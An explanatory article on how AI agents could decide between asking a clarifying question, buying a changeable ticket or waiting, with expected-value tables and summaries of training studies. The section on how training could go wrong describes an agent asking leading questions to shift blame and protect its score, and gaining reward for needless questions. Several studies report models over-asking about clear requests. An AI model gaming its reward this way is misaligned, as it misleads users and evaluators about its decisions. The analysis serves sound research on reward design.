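This gives 16 versions. When the wrong day costs 80, the expected values are as follows, assuming that an agent that asks makes the best available move after hearing her answer:

| Does Ana know her day? | Cost of a question | Price of flexibility | Fixed Friday ticket | Changeable ticket | Ask first | Wait | Best move |
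|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 15 | 68 | 85 | 90 | 75 | Ask |
| Yes | 20 | 15 | 68 | 85 | 80 | 75 | Changeable ticket |
| Yes | 10 | 40 | 68 | 60 | 90 | 75 | Ask |
| Yes | 20 | 40 | 68 | 60 | 80 | 75 | Ask |
| No | 10 | 15 | 68 | 85 | 75 | 75 | Changeable ticket |
| No | 20 | 15 | 68 | 85 | 65 | 75 | Changeable ticket |
| No | 10 | 40 | 68 | 60 | 65 | 75 | Wait |
| No | 20 | 40 | 68 | 60 | 55 | 75 | Wait |

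When the wrong day lowers a ticket's value by only 10, a fixed Friday ticket is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. Booking it is the best move in all eight remaining versions.

The agent's score is the value it loses compared with the best move:

Value lost = expected value of the best move − expected value of the agent's move

If Ana knows her day, a question costs 10, and flexibility costs 15, then an agent that buys the fixed ticket loses 90 − 68 = 22. The loss is still 22 if Ana turns out to want Friday, because the test should judge the decision regardless of luck. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a similar score, based on how much a decision raises the expected cost, assuming the agent makes the best choices afterwards.

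Simple habits do badly on this test:

| Strategy | Average value lost when the wrong day costs 80 | When it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy a fixed Friday ticket | 15.1 | 0 |
| Always ask first | 8.1 | 13.0 |
| Always buy a changeable ticket | 10.6 | 23.5 |
| Always wait | 8.1 | 21.0 |
| Ask or buy a fixed ticket, whichever is better | 6.6 | 0 |

The strategy in the last row makes perfect use of the two moves that most current tests offer. It still loses 6.6 on average when the stakes are high, because it never buys flexibility or waits. Researchers should report the results for each version as well as the averages, because the averages depend on how many versions of each kind they include.

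The note could state the downsides of each move as numbers or only describe them, for example by saying that Ana would miss her daughter's birthday if she flew on the wrong day. Numbers would test whether the agent can compare the moves, while descriptions would also test whether it can judge how much each downside matters. An agent that did well only with numbers would be able to compare the moves but not to estimate their value.

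The simulated Ana should sometimes answer as undecided people do, for example with "Friday, I suppose." If that answer leads the agent to buy a fixed ticket, the result is worth only 58, which is 27 less than if it had bought the changeable ticket for an extra 15.

The test should also check whether the agent tells Ana that she can switch days on a changeable ticket. A test that scored only the purchase would value the ticket at 85 even if she never learned she could switch.

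Researchers would need to test the same choices in other settings, such as booking a venue or clearing out old files, so that an agent couldn't do well just by learning about airline tickets. They would also need realistic costs for an agent's questions, since the 10 and 20 here are invented. They could estimate these costs by interrupting people during real work and measuring how much those people would pay to avoid the next message.

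## How could an agent be trained to choose well?

After a language model has learned to produce text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters read a conversation and compare possible next replies, and the training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they preferred. Raters can judge an answer by reading it, but they rate a question before the user has replied, so they can't see whether it helped.

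### Why rating single replies discourages questions

Suppose Ana asks an agent for a flight home, and a rater compares two replies. One proposes a Friday flight with times and a price, and the other asks which day she needs. The rater doesn't see Ana's answer or the ticket it would lead to, so the proposal looks complete and the question looks like a delay.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this is why models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. Research by Shaikh and colleagues, cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), offers some support, since it linked preference training to fewer follow-up questions.

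*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply asked what the user wanted. A language model rated the code as more helpful, although it was wrong. When the rating took account of the conversation that would follow, the question scored much higher than the code.

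### Rating the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi's method judges a reply by where it leads:

1. The model drafts several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated user for each possible meaning of the request replies to each clarifying question.
3. The model answers each user. The score of a draft is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.
4. If the direct answer scores as well as a question, the direct answer wins.

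If a request has three meanings, a direct answer suits one user in three, but a good question can lead to the right answer for every user. If the request has one meaning and the model can already answer it correctly, both drafts score 1 and the tie rule favours the direct answer. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred draft more likely and the rejected one less likely.

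They tested three small models on factual questions that people had typed into Google. These are the scores out of 100 for how well the models' answers matched the expected ones:

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with further training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
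| Always asks, with further training on the turns that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the turns that follow | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ratings based on later turns helped all three models, while ratings of single replies helped one and made little difference to the other two. But the models in the last row, which asked about 56 to 61 per cent of the time, gained much less. The method was better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. The Llama 2 version's choices about when to ask matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for random choices.

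Even the improvement in the questions they asked may be overstated. Asking also raised Llama 2's score on questions with a single meaning, from 25 to 38. The simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies may have given hints that someone typing a question into Google couldn't give.

### Learning from simulated users

STaR-GATE, an earlier method, also scored questions by what they led to. It worked in rounds:

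1. GPT-4 read a made-up person's profile and wrote an ideal reply to that person's request.
2. A smaller model, which could not see the profile, held ten conversations with another model playing the person.
3. The method kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable.
4. It trained the smaller model on the questions in that conversation and on the model's own final reply, then started again.

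After two rounds of training, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks. Training on the final reply in step 4 was essential, because a model trained only on the questions became worse at answering. Andukuri and colleagues warn that such a model may end up always asking. A model trained on GPT-4's ideal replies learned to state personal details that nobody had told it.

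CollabLLM scores every kind of reply, including drafts and suggestions. For each possible reply, the method simulates the next few turns several times and averages this reward:

Reward = success at the task − penalty for length + a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was

The best of the trained versions solved 16.5 per cent of maths problems and 14 per cent of coding problems, compared with 12.5 and 11 per cent for the same model when instructed to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the untrained model. Some people complained that it asked for information they had already given.

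CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often on a separate set of questions about short texts. It did so on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the untrained model, but also on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, applied a similar idea to an agent that acts as well as talks. Their agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences. A "teacher" model that knows the preferences watches each step and says what it would do. If the teacher would add almonds to the cereal and the agent would not, the agent writes a question that might have helped, such as which toppings the user likes. The method then calculates

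Usefulness of a question = probability of the teacher's action with the question − probability without it

If the result is high enough, DPO trains the agent to ask that question at that point. Otherwise, it usually trains the agent to copy the teacher's action, unless the agent had assigned that action a very low probability.

The trained agent satisfied 43 per cent of new users' preferences, up from 34 per cent before training. Another agent, which only copied the actions of a teacher that never needed to ask questions, satisfied 16.5 per cent. That was worse than the 29 per cent satisfied by an untrained agent that never asked any. But the trained agent asked between nine and ten questions per breakfast, when only five or six preferences usually applied. Patel and colleagues attribute the extra questions to a reward that did not penalise asking.

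### Charging for questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the charge into the reward directly:

Reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100. The model receives α and β before each conversation and can guess, list several answers or ask a question. After training, it asked questions in 55 per cent of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43 per cent when α was 2 and 18 per cent when α was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties that were not used in training.

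Reinforcement learning offers another way to impose a charge. A model tries different replies, and training strengthens those that earn more reward than usual. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, used it to train a small coding model with a limit on its average number of questions:

Maximise the average share of tests passed, with an average of at most d questions per problem

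The training finds the charge per question, λ, by itself. After each batch of problems it makes the adjustment

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (average number of questions − d)

and never lets λ fall below zero. If d is 0.75 and the model has been asking 0.95 questions per problem, the charge rises by 0.02. The method counts every question separately, so the model can't save anything by putting five into one message.

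The researchers tested the model on 417 programming problems with deliberately faulty descriptions. They ran the training twice for each limit shown here:

| Limit on questions per problem | Questions asked | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1 | 0.86 in the better run | 76.4% and 77.8% |

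With a limit of 0.75, the model passed more tests while asking fewer questions. Limits of 0 and 0.25 made it worse than the untrained model, and limits above 1 brought no further gain. Some of the improvement came from better programming, since the trained model still passed 7 percentage points more tests than the untrained one when each asked exactly one question. Every description in the test was faulty, so the results do not show whether the model would avoid asking questions about a clear request.

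Rajput and Vogelstein choose the limit, and training sets λ to whatever penalty enforces it, so λ does not measure how much an interruption bothers anyone. For Ana's assistant, the penalty should start from the 10 she would give up to avoid a message.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward useful questions and penalise needless ones with a method called CIGAsk:

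Reward = accuracy of the answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus for the decision to ask

The information gain is how much the user's reply raises the logarithm of the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4 (about 1.4), and the question earns about 0.42. The bonus is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and −0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

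Removing parts of the reward shows what each one does. These results are for questions about financial documents:

| Version | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The bonus mainly taught the model to ask questions, and information gain made them more useful. But only about 16 per cent of requests in this collection were ambiguous. At these rates, roughly three in five of the requests the model asked about were already clear.

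### Why such an agent never buys flexibility

In nearly all this training, the simulated user knows the answer to any sensible question. If Ana always knows which day she will travel, asking first scores 90 and buying the changeable ticket scores 85. Reinforcement learning strengthens the higher-scoring choice, so the assistant learns to ask on every trip. The changeable ticket is never the best choice in training, so more training of the same kind strengthens the habit.

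Raising the penalty for a question to 20 would not solve this. Asking would then earn 80, so the assistant would learn to buy the changeable ticket every time. It would still not have learned to tell whether a traveller has decided.

The simulated Ana therefore has to be undecided on some trips. If the assistant can see her calendar, including any negotiation that may run late, it can learn when to ask her and when to buy flexibility.

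*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this kind of training. Its simulated users start with a vague wish, such as a poem about an animal. They discover that they want the poem to be about a cat only when the model offers a cat or asks about one directly. The model earns a point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses up to one point for a long reply.

CollabLLM did slightly worse than the untrained model with these users on all three tasks, because it kept asking questions they could not answer. With another small model, DiscoverLLM scored 45 for wishes discovered in creative writing, compared with 39 for the same model under instructions to help users explore. In a study of 75 people, with about 25 in each group, 84 per cent of those using DiscoverLLM rated the conversation 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80 per cent of those using the untrained model,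 a difference of one person.

These users are like the person buying a first pair of hiking boots, who can decide once someone shows her examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out events outside the conversation, such as Ana's negotiation.

### A reward for Ana's assistant

A reward that covers all three moves could be

Reward = value of the outcome − price of flexibility − cost of questions

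The cost of staying flexible includes any rise in fares while the assistant waits. For each simulated trip, a computer would pick Ana's day using the usual probabilities. It would tell the simulated Ana the day immediately on some trips, and only after the negotiation ended on others. When she didn't yet know the day, she would answer questions with "I don't know yet" or "Friday, I suppose."

When she is undecided, the average rewards are:

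| What the assistant does | Value of the outcome | Price of flexibility | Cost of questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a changeable ticket and tells her she can switch | 100 | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Asks, then buys a changeable ticket and tells her | 100 | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Waits until she knows | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Asks, hears "Friday, I suppose" and buys a fixed ticket | 68 | 0 | 10 | 58 |
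| Buys a changeable Friday ticket but never tells her | 68 | 15 | 0 | 53 |

The reward has to come after the trip, because the last two purchases may look fine on the day the assistant makes them.

Training also has to allow for luck. Suppose it simulates one trip ten times and keeps only the best attempt, as STaR-GATE does with conversations. If the user needs to travel on Friday, a fixed Friday ticket earns 100, compared with 85 for a changeable ticket. If the user needs Saturday, a fixed Saturday ticket wins. The assistant would learn from lucky guesses and never from a changeable ticket. Berant and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging the reward for each sequence of moves over everything the user might have meant, before choosing which sequence to teach.

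Researchers have built parts of such a simulator. The simulated user in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) says "I don't know" when its profile has no answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes users whose wishes change during a conversation. It starts from a problem with a known answer and works backwards to create the earlier wishes, so a program can still check the final result.

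### How the training could go wrong

An agent might learn to ask in order to shift blame. Suppose the people who score the assistant forgive a wrong ticket if Ana approved it. The assistant then gains by asking "Shall I book Friday?" even when she can't know whether Friday is right, because her "yes" protects its score. Scoring the outcome the same way whether or not she approved, as the reward above does, removes this incentive.

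Rewards for useful questions would also help. CIGAsk counts no information gain for a reply that brings the model no closer to the right answer. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards questions only if the final answer is correct, and adjusts the reward for how efficient and helpful they were. But both methods can give an agent extra reward for asking, so it might score higher by asking and then answering correctly than by answering correctly straight away. A penalty for every question would reduce that incentive.

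Another likely failure is that the agent hedges every time, by buying the changeable ticket or listing every possible answer. Before training, Berant and colleagues' model gave several answers to 64 per cent of ambiguous questions, even though its instructions stated a penalty for each word. Training with that penalty reduced the share to 18 per cent. Similarly, training for Ana's assistant should subtract the full fee from its reward and include trips on which flexibility is a waste of money, such as those where Friday is 90 per cent certain.

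A version of DiscoverLLM trained only on examples of good conversations kept offering options when it should have settled on one. Further training on comparisons between better and worse replies made it alternate more between exploring and finishing the work. Even so, some people in the study found its options "overwhelming".

Finally, an agent may learn the habits of the simulated user rather than how to help people. If the simulated Ana always replies immediately and fully, the assistant never learns what to do when she ignores a message. Zhang, Knox and Choi used different simulators for training and testing, so that a model could not succeed by adapting to the training simulator. STaR-GATE and DiscoverLLM also kept their advantage when other language models simulated the user.

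These checks are useful, but all the simulated users were cooperative language models and may share the same unrealistic habits. Training with simulators that copy people's incomplete replies, like the one built for Ask2Decide, should help more. Developers also need to test the finished agent with real people. Empower trains an agent on finished programs instead of with simulated users, but this teaches the agent when to stop, not what to ask.

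### Training or calculating at the time of use

An agent can also work out the value of a question during the conversation, without special training, as REVOIR does. The evidence on whether this works better than training is mixed. REVOIR satisfied more preferences than Patel and colleagues' trained agent and asked about a fifth as many questions. But that agent's training did not penalize asking questions, so the result is only weak evidence about how REVOIR would compare with an agent whose training did.

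Simply telling a model to think about penalties worked badly in Berant and colleagues' experiments. On ambiguous factual questions, their small model earned an average reward of −20 when it reasoned about the penalties before choosing, 1 when it always answered directly and 7 after training. Larger models also had trouble. As the penalty for asking questions rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, going from 24 per cent of the time to 50 per cent. The later Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 34 to 22 per cent, but listed several answers far too often.

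Newer models may handle stated costs better. When researchers had GPT-6 Astra write down the best action for each preference the person might have, it made fewer mistakes about when to ask.

REVOIR does more than tell a model to think, but its calculation takes time. With five possible questions and five interpretations, it must simulate 25 replies before it sends one message. Training takes more work at the start, but the agent can then decide quickly. Li and colleagues needed 22 hours on eight powerful chips to train their larger model.

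An agent that calculates is easier to adapt to one person. REVOIR penalises a message only if it exceeds the user's word limit, and the penalty grows with the excess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can therefore change the limit without retraining the model. Berant and colleagues' model can also adapt, because it learned to respond to different penalties, but it can choose only among the moves it practised. If an airline introduced a free 24-hour hold on seats, an agent that calculated could consider it immediately, provided it noticed the offer and estimated its value correctly.

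The two approaches can work together. Training could improve the agent's probability estimates and its questions, and teach it to notice when someone is undecided. The agent could then compare the downsides of its options for each decision. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) sets up decisions in a similar way, with probabilities for what the agent can't see and a reward that shrinks as it gathers more information. A trained habit may be enough for a routine choice, but the agent has good reason to work through the comparison before buying a nonrefundable ticket.
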